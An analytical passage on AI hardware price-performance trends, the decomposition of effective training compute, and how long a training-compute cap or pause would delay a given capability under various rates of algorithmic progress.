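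The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, is higher, with performance per dollar growing about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI added up the performance of 24 kinds of AI chip sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers spent on them.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Because growth was so uneven, the estimated annual rate depends on how one fits the trend line. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

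This probably isn't an acceleration. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the 2016 P100 on the same measure, which is also 1.49× a year. The 2022 study covered an earlier period and many ordinary graphics cards, and it didn't account for the shift to shorter number formats. A range of 1.3× to 1.5× a year covers most of the evidence.

A higher hardware rate also lowers estimates of algorithmic progress that are based on falling prices, such as the one by Gundlach and colleagues. Using 1.49× instead of 1.32× for hardware reduces the estimated algorithmic rate by about 11%.

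### Transistors, design and precision

A chip gets faster when its maker fits more transistors onto it, arranges them better for AI or lets it use less precise numbers. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman held precision fixed at 16 bits and found that performance per chip grew 36% a year. Rahman attributes this to higher transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI, but does not measure how much each contributed.

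Epoch AI finds that machine-learning performance has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015 when the number format is allowed to vary. Lower precision can account for most of the difference between this and Rahman's figure. Common formats for AI shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which together increase speed by up to 8×, or about 1.23× a year over ten years. Dividing 1.6 by 1.23 gives 1.3, which is close to Rahman's figure.

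Epoch AI thinks developers have used up most of the easy gains from lower precision, since a 4-bit number has little or no room to shrink. Performance per chip may therefore grow more slowly. This would affect the 49% trend in performance per dollar less, because that trend mostly excludes gains from lower precision.

### One pair of chips, two rates

The gain in performance per dollar from the A100 (2020) to the H100 (2022) depends on the number format used to compare them. Using peak speeds with 8-bit numbers on both chips, Epoch AI counts 147,645 A100s as equal to 46,554 H100s, which makes one H100 worth 3.17 A100s. The same dataset prices the A100 at $12,000 and the H100 at $25,000, so the H100 costs 2.08 times as much and offers 1.52 times the performance per dollar.

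But the A100 handles 8-bit numbers only as integers, and developers usually trained on it in 16 bits. A developer who moved to 8-bit training on the H100 would see about twice that gain.

| Format | H100 speed relative to A100 | Gain in performance per dollar | Yearly rate over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit on both chips | 3.2× | 1.5× | 1.23× |
| 16-bit on the A100, 8-bit on the H100 | 6.3× | 3.0× | 1.74× |

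Computation becomes ten times cheaper in 11 years at the first rate and in about four at the second. The second rate describes what this developer gained, but it's a bad forecast because nobody can keep halving the number of bits. The 8-bit comparison also depends on the H100's price. At the 2023 price of $30,000, the gain is only 1.27×, or 1.13× a year.

### Memory and networking

A chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. To generate one token, it must read from memory the parameters the model is using and stored results from the text so far. In large training runs, thousands of chips must also exchange results continually. Faster memory and better connections can therefore raise real performance even if peak FLOP per second stays the same.

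AI agents depend especially on memory because they work through long documents and many steps. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built AgentX, a public benchmark that tests chips on coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context. In these sessions, the chip can reuse saved results for more than 95% of the input if it has room to store them.

Epoch AI estimated that, at the end of 2025, the AI chips in its sales data could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running one open model. The estimate varies 40-fold depending on the length of the text in each request.

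### Performance per dollar, performance per chip and installed capacity

Performance per dollar determines how much computing power a fixed budget can buy. Performance per chip affects how many chips a developer needs and how easily inspectors can find them. Total installed computing power limits how much computing everyone can do combined. All three are growing at different rates, and people often quote one when they mean another.

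Installed capacity grows fastest because companies buy more chips each year as well as better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6× a year, so total performance rose about 2.5× a year. Hardware costs rose 1.9× a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives about 1.3× a year in performance per dollar, the same as in the older GPU studies.

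For example, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of those shipments doubled, because more of the chips were powerful models.

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July.

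Sales add to the stock of chips, which can grow at a different rate than sales do. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. This estimate is based on chips sold, some of which may wait months for a data centre or never run.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured the capacity to run AI agents, using an index that includes memory and the connections between chips. This capacity grew 4.6× in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×, so the average unit of computing power became almost 1.8 times as useful for running agents. This growth matters for a pause because agents can do research, but it does not mean developers could train models 4.6 times as large.

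| Quantity | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, across chip generations | about 1.3× | Since the early 2010s |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold | 1.49× | 2023–2025 |
| Performance per chip | about 1.6× | Since 2015 |
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Total computing power sold to date | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | One year, reported in November 2026 |

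Better chips and higher spending contribute about equally to the growth in computing power sold. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of spending at the end of 2024 and $60 billion a year later, a rise of 1.6×. The computing power it bought rose 2.8×.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Performance per dollar can fall even when chips improve. If a new chip is twice as fast but costs 2.5 times as much, performance per dollar falls by a fifth. Prices can rise that much when demand grows faster than factories can expand.

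Memory has recently been the main bottleneck in AI chip production. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in quantity. According to Epoch AI, a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, held back chip production in late 2024, and a shortage of memory held it back through 2025. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. It was still the bottleneck in October 2026, when *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used expected memory shipments to forecast how many AI chips the industry could make.

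The shortage has spread to other kinds of memory because the same companies also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles. In July, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) reported that Nvidia was reducing the memory in its next AI systems to keep deliveries on schedule. The main shortage was in low-power memory, which is common in phones. A system with less memory can have the same peak FLOP per second and still do less useful work.

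Memory makes up 63% of component costs, so doubling its price would raise the total cost of components by 63%. How much of that increase buyers pay depends on the seller's profit margin. Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make and could absorb some of the increase. Google and Amazon pay close to production cost for the chips they design, so they would bear more of it.

Epoch AI's 49% trend ends in 2025 and uses a single price for most chips, so it cannot show how much the shortage has slowed progress. Any such slowdown might not last, because prices could fall quickly once memory makers expand, bringing performance per dollar back towards its earlier path.

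### How a pause would affect chips

A cap on training compute would not stop chipmakers from improving their products. Demand for chips would fall but probably not collapse, because companies would still want them to run existing models and test research ideas. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research computing.

In the 2023 boom that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power sold each quarter grew sixfold in a year, while performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024. Factories raised output quickly, but better chips had to wait until engineers finished the next generation. If falling demand works the same way, a pause would reduce sales within months but slow the improvement of chips only after several years. This evidence is weak because it comes from one boom that fell between two generations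 of chips.

In the short run, lower demand could make computation cheaper, because sellers would have to cut their margins. Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch AI prices at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at its sale price. Part of that gap comes from the chip's design, and the rest is Nvidia's margin. A developer with a fixed budget might gain more from price cuts in the first year of a pause than from a year of ordinary chip progress.

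A limit on chip production would directly affect the installed stock of chips. It looks more practical than most limits because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Chips would become scarce and therefore expensive, as memory did in 2026. If the limit allowed a fixed number of chips each year, the computing power added annually could still grow 1.6× a year as each chip improved, or more than tenfold in five years. A limit on total computing power would prevent this growth.

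### How long chips last

If chip production stopped, the installed stock could only shrink. Epoch AI found that leading chip designs are used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years, measured from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Across the designs studied, from Nvidia's V100 onward, this period ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

That figure is a poor measure of how quickly chips wear out. Developers switch to newer chips because they do more work per dollar and per watt, and the old ones remain in wide use for other jobs. If there were no newer chips to buy, developers would have no reason to stop using the old ones.

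The stock of chips would also be young. New flagship chips make up most of the world's AI computing power within three years of their release. If total capacity had been growing 2.6× a year, about 62% of it would be less than a year old on the day production stopped, and about 85% would be less than two years old.

How fast such a stock would shrink depends on how often chips fail, which frontier-use figures do not measure. If 5% failed each year, half would still work after 13.5 years. The half-life would be 6.6 years at a 10% annual failure rate and about three years at 20%. Real failure rates may rise with age, although owners could slow the loss by running chips more gently or salvaging parts.

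Even a severely depleted stock would allow large training runs. At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. A halt in production would stop the largest possible run from growing, but wear alone would take decades to make a 10²⁵ FLOP run impossible.

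## How algorithms, hardware and spending combine into effective compute growth

Cheaper chips are only one reason the largest training runs keep growing in effective compute. Developers also spend more on each run and train with better algorithms and data. The training compute C in the formula E = A × C equals the money a developer spends on a run, S, times the FLOP that each dollar buys, P. Effective compute is therefore a product of three factors:

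E = S × P × A

Each factor grows by some multiple g in a year. The multiples multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln g_E = ln g_S + ln g_P + ln g_A

A factor's share of effective compute growth is the logarithm of the factor's growth multiple divided by the logarithm of the overall multiple. If spending and algorithmic efficiency both double while FLOP per dollar stays the same, effective compute rises fourfold. Spending and algorithmic efficiency each contribute one of the two doublings, so each has a share of one half.

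### The sum with current figures

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5× a year. Dividing the first by the second gives growth in FLOP per dollar of 1.43× a year. This is close to the 1.49× that Epoch AI measured for chips sold since 2023, although the periods differ. For algorithmic efficiency, the table uses both the 3× estimated from pretraining and Anson Ho's best guess of 10×, which includes post-training.

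| Factor | Yearly growth | Share if algorithms improve 3× | Share if algorithms improve 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the run | 3.5× | 46% | 32% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.43× | 13% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× or 10× | 41% | 59% |
| Effective compute | 15× or 50× | 100% | 100% |

At 15× a year, effective compute doubles about every three months. Hardware has the smallest share in both cases.

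Almost all the uncertainty in effective compute growth comes from algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the growth of training compute, while Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress is 2× to 50×. If the errors in these two estimates are independent, the 80% interval for the 50× total is about 10× to 250×, hardly wider than if only algorithmic progress were uncertain.

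But the errors may partly cancel. If researchers underestimate the compute behind new models by half, they will credit the missing factor of two to algorithms, and the product of the two estimates will stay the same.

### The estimate of over 10× a year

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that effective training compute from pretraining grows by over 10× a year. Compute for notable frontier training runs has grown 4.5× a year since 2010, and they multiplied this by algorithmic progress of 3× a year to get 13.5×. They then multiplied by another 3× for post-training, an informal figure from Anthropic, to get more than 30× a year.

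Using the latest figure of 5× for annual compute growth instead of 4.5× raises the pretraining figure from 13.5× to 15×, so the estimate still holds. But it was uncertain, because the interval for compute growth between 2022 and 2024 ran from 1.5× to 11.8× a year. With algorithmic progress at 3× a year, that range alone would allow effective compute to grow anywhere from 4.5× to 35× a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare GPT-2 with GPT-4, which came out about four years later and had 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute. That is growth of 18× to 32× a year, faster than their own trend, though a comparison of two models depends heavily on the choice of models.

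Estimates for the newest runs are rougher still. When Epoch AI published the 5× trend, the largest training run it knew of was Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos and Spud, the large models that Anthropic and OpenAI finished in early 2026. The calculation assumes 200,000 H100s, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, running for three months at 40% utilisation. This gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 2.6 times Grok 4's total, about eight months later. That pace would be around 4× a year, in line with the trend, but the number of chips is a guess.

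The most capable model is not always the one with the most training compute. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why GPT-5 used less.

### How much of past progress came from compute

Ho and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 2014 to 2023. They multiplied an extrapolated 22,000× gain from algorithms by roughly millionfold growth in training compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for 58% of this increase and algorithms for 42%. The millionfold figure is a little high, because compute that doubles every six months grows about 260,000-fold in nine years. Using the lower figure would reduce compute's share to 56%.

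They also divided the gains using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. This is necessary because a factor's effect depends on whether the others have already changed. In an invented example, an old model has a perplexity of 40. A newer model's compute alone would lower it to 30, the newer training methods alone to 35, and both together to 27. Adding the compute lowers perplexity by 10 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 9. Adding the methods lowers it by 5 or 3, an average of 4. Compute is therefore credited with 9 of the 13 points, or 69%.

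Applied to pairs of real models, this method attributes 60–95% of the gains to compute, meaning larger models and more text, and 5–40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share was largest between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, at 41%, and smallest between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2, at 5%.

Ho and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered relatively less since companies began scaling up quickly around 2018. The low share for GPT-2 is partly due to the choice of models compared, since GPT-2 came out only a year after the Transformer and algorithms had little time to improve. But even between the 2012 network and GPT-3, algorithms account for only 19%, less than half their share on the logarithmic scale. The logarithmic method divides the growth in effective compute, while the other divides the fall in perplexity.

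### Why the split depends on the fitted equation

The ten best-performing versions of the team's equation together give a halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. If training compute doubles every six months, algorithms account for 80% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute at a halving time of 1.5 months and 25% at 17.6 months. With the six-year halving time from Whitfill's rough correction, they would account for 8%.

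The data only weakly constrain how much of the gain comes from better methods and how much from scale. Some versions of the equation let better methods change how steeply loss falls with scale, and these predict held-out results almost as well as the main version. In these versions, part of the gain appears only when both methods and scale change, so any division of the gain between them is partly a convention.

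Estimates of the compute gain from the Transformer depend heavily on the method. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to it was equivalent to using 7.2× as much compute at 10²⁵ FLOP (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×) and 6.6× at 10²² FLOP, so the gain barely changes with scale in their equation. An older comparison they cite, based on one translation test, found a gain of 61×. Gundlach and colleagues give the Transformer's scaling line its own slope, so the gain can vary with scale, and extrapolate to a gain in the hundreds at 10²³ FLOP.

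### Gains that need both better methods and larger runs

If a method works better in larger runs, A depends on C. In the simplest case, A = k × C^s, where s is positive and k rises as researchers find better methods. Effective compute is then k × C^(1+s), so part of the growth attributed to algorithms in the three-factor formula comes from larger runs.

By the MIT group's figures, algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5× a year from 2017 to 2025 while compute grew 4.2×, but efficiency would have grown only about 1.9× a year in runs of a fixed, small size. Algorithms account for 47% of the growth in effective compute by the usual method, but only 24% if they are credited with just the 1.9×.

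That correction is probably too large for recent progress, because it uses the old LSTM as its baseline. In Davidson's invented example of a company that measures its progress every year, the gain is 3.3× with growing compute and 2.5× with fixed compute. Only about a quarter of the algorithmic gain would then be attributed to compute instead.

The formula can also credit spending with gains that depended on better model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which compares model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, argues that better designs mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible.

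Multiplying compute by efficiency gains does not work for distillation. If the best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a distilled copy matches it with a thirtieth of that compute, the formula implies that the developer could now train a far stronger model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI points out that it could not, because there is no stronger model to copy.

### Longer runs and busier chips

Training compute is also the product of four physical quantities: the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the length of the run and utilisation. Epoch AI estimated how fast each has grown since 2018:

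| Quantity | Yearly growth | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× |

Annual growth in the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of chips multiplies to about 3.6×. Epoch AI found 4.2× when it measured training compute directly, and the figures differ because many models lack data on one or more of the three factors. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation seems to have improved about 1.1× a year, but data were available for only 22 models.

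Run length is easy to overlook in the three-factor formula. If S is the cost of chip time, a run twice as long costs twice as much, so the extra length shows up as spending. If S is the price of the cluster, a run twice as long delivers twice the computation for the same S, so run length becomes a fourth factor. Higher utilisation also raises FLOP per dollar, even when the chips stay the same. Dividing the 1.43× in the first table by the 1.1× from utilisation leaves 1.3×, the long-run rate for hardware alone.

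Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the model has to be ready on a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r. A run of L years then has an effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1/r. With algorithms improving 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, r is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same answer, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020 and will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

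If algorithms improve 10× a year, the best length for a training run is only 4.6 months. Outside estimates cited by gw put the largest runs at three or four months, which would leave little room to lengthen them. The 4.6-month limit may be too low, since developers can still apply new post-training methods after a long pretraining run.

If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, unless developers added chips faster. The world's total AI computing power has been growing about 3.3× a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the world total, which they can do only until they hold a large share of it.

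According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing 4× a year, and OpenAI's is growing 3×. These figures include the cost of running models for customers, so they do not show how fast spending on training runs has grown.

### Post-training and computation at the time of use

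Because loss falls predictably with compute, pretraining gains fit the effective-compute scale fairly well, but improvements made after pretraining do not. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap equals about 19 months of frontier progress at the rate of 14 points a year seen since the first reasoning models.

The gain from post-training could be expressed as the amount of extra pretraining that would have produced the same test score. This compute-equivalent gain would vary by test, since reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a single 3× multiplier for post-training, which hides this variation.

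Reasoning models also use more computation on each task. Epoch AI notes that this change arrived within the same few months as heavier reinforcement learning and visible chains of reasoning, which makes the effects of the three hard to separate.

A trained model's capability varies with how much computation it uses when someone runs it. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) says that some models improve with more computation only up to the most they used on a task in training, while newer ones keep improving beyond that point. A user with a large budget could therefore get results from the newer models that the developer never saw during training. A single value of E cannot describe such a model, because its capability also depends on the computation used per task.

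Developers also use some training compute to reduce the compute needed to run a model, rather than to lower its loss. Patel and Han say that frontier companies train models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. This makes the models smaller for a given capability, and so cheaper to run, both for customers and during reinforcement learning.

### Which factors keep growing during a pause

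A cap on the FLOP of a training run fixes C but leaves several other sources of progress in place:

| Source of growth | Under a training-compute cap |
|---|---|
| More chips in the largest run | Stops once runs reach the cap |
| Longer runs | Stops once runs reach the cap |
| FLOP per dollar | Continues and makes a run at the cap cheaper |
| Better algorithms and data at a fixed scale | Continues |
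| Gains that appear only in larger runs | Stops |
| Post-training | Continues within the cap |
| More computation per task | Continues |

In the example with algorithms at 3×, the effective compute of the largest permitted run would grow 3× a year instead of 15×. Since ln 3 is 41% of ln 15, a gain that used to take one year would take about two and a half. In the example with algorithms at 10×, a gain that used to take one year would take 1.7 years. If algorithms improved 3× a year but half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, depended on larger runs, it would take about five years.

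Davidson accepts that progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow, but counts the fact that METR saw no bottleneck ahead as evidence against this. That evidence comes from a company that was still adding chips, so it may not show what would happen if training runs stopped growing.

The result also depends on whether the law limits FLOP or chips. If it set a fixed limit on chips, developers could still run them for longer, and a pause would make long runs more attractive. If algorithms and hardware together improved only 2× a year, the best run length would be 1/ln 2 years, or about 17 months. A run of that length would use twice as much compute as an 8.6-month run on the same number of chips.

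## How a pause changes the cost of reaching a fixed capability

As algorithms improve, the compute needed for a capability eventually falls to any fixed cap on training runs, and developers can then reach the capability legally. Two factors are needed to estimate when this happens and what reaching the capability costs. Each year, better algorithms and data divide the FLOP needed by *a*, and better hardware multiplies the FLOP that a dollar buys by *h*.

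### The cost formula

Suppose a capability takes F FLOP and K dollars to reach today. A year from now it takes F/a FLOP, and each FLOP costs 1/h as much. These reductions compound, so after T years:

FLOP needed = F / a^T

dollar cost = K / (a × h)^T

Image recognition provides a rough check. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200×. The paper also cites a nine-month halving time for the compute needed and a two-year doubling time for GPU price-performance. Over four years, those rates give a 40× reduction from algorithms and 4× from hardware, or about 160× together, which is close to the observed fall.

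Suppose a capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today. At the earlier figure of $6 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips would cost about $600 million. Servers, electricity and staff might bring the total to $1 billion. The table shows how the cost falls if price-performance improves 1.3× a year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | $513 million | $135 million | $35 million |
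| 3× | $256 million | $17 million | $1.1 million |
| 10× | $77 million | $455,000 | $2,700 |
| 60× | $13 million | $2,100 | $0.35 |

The 60× rate comes from less than three years of data and is implausible as a long-run forecast. As the last column shows, it implies that training one of today's largest models would cost 35 cents in 2031. Even 10× a year is hard to believe for five years, since it would put such a model within a hobbyist's budget.

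The formula covers only the cost of training. Reasoning models can do well with less training because they use more computation on each task, so the total cost of completing a task may fall more slowly than the cost of training. Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, thinks running costs matter little for catastrophic misuse and cites a study in which AI-written software exploits cost about $24 each. Rohin Shah replied that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can usefully do today.

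### When a cap in FLOP stops binding

Cheaper hardware doesn't help a developer get around a cap in FLOP, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts the same whatever it costs. Only a matters. The cap stops preventing a capability when F / a^T has fallen to the level of the cap, which happens after

T = ln(F / cap) / ln a

years. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a capability that needs 10²⁷, algorithms have to close a thousandfold gap. One proposed treaty on superintelligence uses this cap and assumes that the compute needed falls 3× a year, according to Forethought. The next table gives the number of years until the capability can be reached under that cap and two others.

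| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Cap at 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 11.4 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Because T depends on the logarithm of the gap, each tenfold cut in the cap adds the same amount of time. That is 5.7 years if algorithms improve 1.5× a year, but only one year if they improve 10×. Tightening the cap therefore does little to offset fast progress. If algorithms improved 10× a year instead of 3×, the cap would have to be 2,000 times lower to last the same 6.3 years. That is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than researchers used to develop FlashAttention.

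Hardware progress does weaken limits on money or on the number of chips. Suppose the law sets each kind of limit a thousandfold below what the capability needs today, with price-performance growing 1.3× a year and the speed of each chip growing 1.6×. The capability then comes within the limit after this many years:

| What the law limits | Algorithms 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
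| FLOP in the run | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Dollars spent on the run | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Number of chips, for a run of fixed length | 7.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

Hardware progress matters most when algorithms improve slowly. If algorithms improve 1.5× a year, a limit on chips lasts less than half as long as a limit on FLOP, but at 10× a year it lasts only six months less. Capping FLOP instead of chips, or tightening the rules as chips improve, would therefore extend a pause more if the policy also slowed algorithmic research.

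### Capabilities that some model already has

Outside estimates put the training compute of the largest models of early 2026 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would limit new runs to about a thousandth of that. Developers trying to match those models under the cap would be catching up to an existing capability, so catch-up rates are the natural guide to how long it would take. At Scher's central estimate of 20× a year, the thousandfold gap would close in 2.3 years.

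That rate may not last through a pause, because some of the measured progress depends on learning from new, better models, and a pause would leave followers with only the existing ones. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the cost of running models has fallen mostly because developers distill ever-better frontier models into small ones. If so, the models available when a pause begins would provide one large gain rather than a gain every year. If distillation cut the compute needed by 30× once, as in the DistilBERT example, and algorithms then improved 3× a year, the gap would close in 3.2 years instead of 6.3.

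Developers can limit that one-time gain by restricting access to their models. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. But developers cannot withdraw model weights they have already released, so the gain would be hard to prevent for open models.

The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning to argue that a pause in the United States alone would also slow China. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill, and worse algorithms and models to steal, than if American companies had not paused. The argument applies to capabilities beyond the current frontier and is weaker for those that American models already have.

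### Capabilities that no model has reached

Developers pursuing a new capability have no existing model with that capability to learn from, and no proof that it is achievable. Frontier progress is therefore a better guide than catch-up progress, and it is probably slower. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

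A commenter on Scher's post concluded that the 60× figure may be less dire for governance than it looks. If cheap models depend on expensive ones, a cap would stop developers from training the expensive models and therefore the cheap ones.

A compute cap also widens the gap that algorithmic progress has to close. Suppose the capability would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, 100 times as much as the largest known training runs. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, algorithms would have to become 100,000 times more efficient. That takes 28 years if efficiency grows 1.5× a year, 10.5 years at 3× and five years at 10×.

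But F is only a guess for a capability that no model has. If the true requirement were 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁹, the cap would expire 4.2 years sooner at 3× a year. Developers might also reach the capability through post-training, without improving pretraining. For example, DeepSeek's April 2026 preview of V4 Flash scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. A further round of fine-tuning raised the model's score to 50 by the end of July, above the larger V4 Pro's 44.

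### Slower research under a cap

These figures all assume that algorithms improve at a constant rate. But researchers under the cap would need a thousandfold gain that works at 10²⁴ FLOP, without the gains that depend on larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that compute limits, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, partly because scale-dependent improvements are harder to find in small tests. At their fixed-compute rate of about 1.9× a year, closing the thousandfold gap would take 10.8 years. That rate comes from runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the size the cap allows, so it could be too low.

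Research would slow further if the chips available for experiments stopped increasing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and X is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. When X grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth too:

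growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

Both rates are logarithmic. If the growth of experiment compute halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves as well. If experiment compute stops growing, A keeps rising, but more and more slowly:

A = (1 + β × r × T)^(1/β)

Here r is the logarithmic growth rate at the moment when X stops growing, and A equals 1 at that moment.

Suppose experiment compute had been growing 4× a year and efficiency 3× a year. If λ, the exponent for compute in the earlier production function, is 0.4, then β is about 0.5. After experiment compute stopped growing, efficiency would improve 2.4× in the first year and 14× over five years, compared with 243× over five years at its old pace. A thousandfold gain would take about 56 years.

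The 56-year figure is an extreme case because the model assumes experiment compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues call that assumption contestable and point out that it rules out a rapid acceleration driven by AI researchers. They tested another part of their model, the link between training compute and the length of software tasks a system can complete, and found that it held fairly well in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. That test doesn't show whether research slows when experiment compute stops growing.

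In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour as a second input. If labour accounted for 60% of research effort and kept growing as fast as compute used to, algorithms would improve about 1.9× a year even with experiment compute held fixed, and the thousandfold gap would close in 10.5 years. AI assistance could keep effective labour growing at that rate, provided running the AI systems didn't take too many chips from experiments.

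Their main forecast assumes no ban and uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Under this forecast, AI systems that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A cap on training runs alone would leave research chips free, so the longest estimates require a second limit, on experiment compute.

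### Faster research with AI assistance

AI assistance, by contrast, raises a. If it raised progress from 3× to 9× a year, as in the earlier example, the thousandfold gap would close in 3.1 years. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who goes by Tenobrus and thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Tenobrus therefore considers pretraining loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

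Developers might also begin a pause with methods they had not yet used in a large run, as gw believes OpenAI had before its 2026 models. If those methods were worth 5×, they would reduce the remaining gap from 1,000× to 200× on the first day. At 3× a year, the cap would last 4.8 years instead of 6.3.

### A rate that changes partway through

Since these influences would come at different times, a single yearly rate is unlikely to hold throughout a pause. The formula extends easily to several periods, because the logarithmic gains add up:

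ln(F / cap) = T₁ × ln a₁ + T₂ × ln a₂ + …

T₁ is the number of years at rate a₁, T₂ is the number at rate a₂, and so on. The cap expires once the sum on the right reaches ln(F / cap), which is 6.9 when F is 1,000 times the cap.

| Path of algorithmic progress | Years until a thousandfold gap closes |
|---|---|
| 3× a year throughout | 6.3 |
| 3× for two years, then 1.5× | 13.6 |
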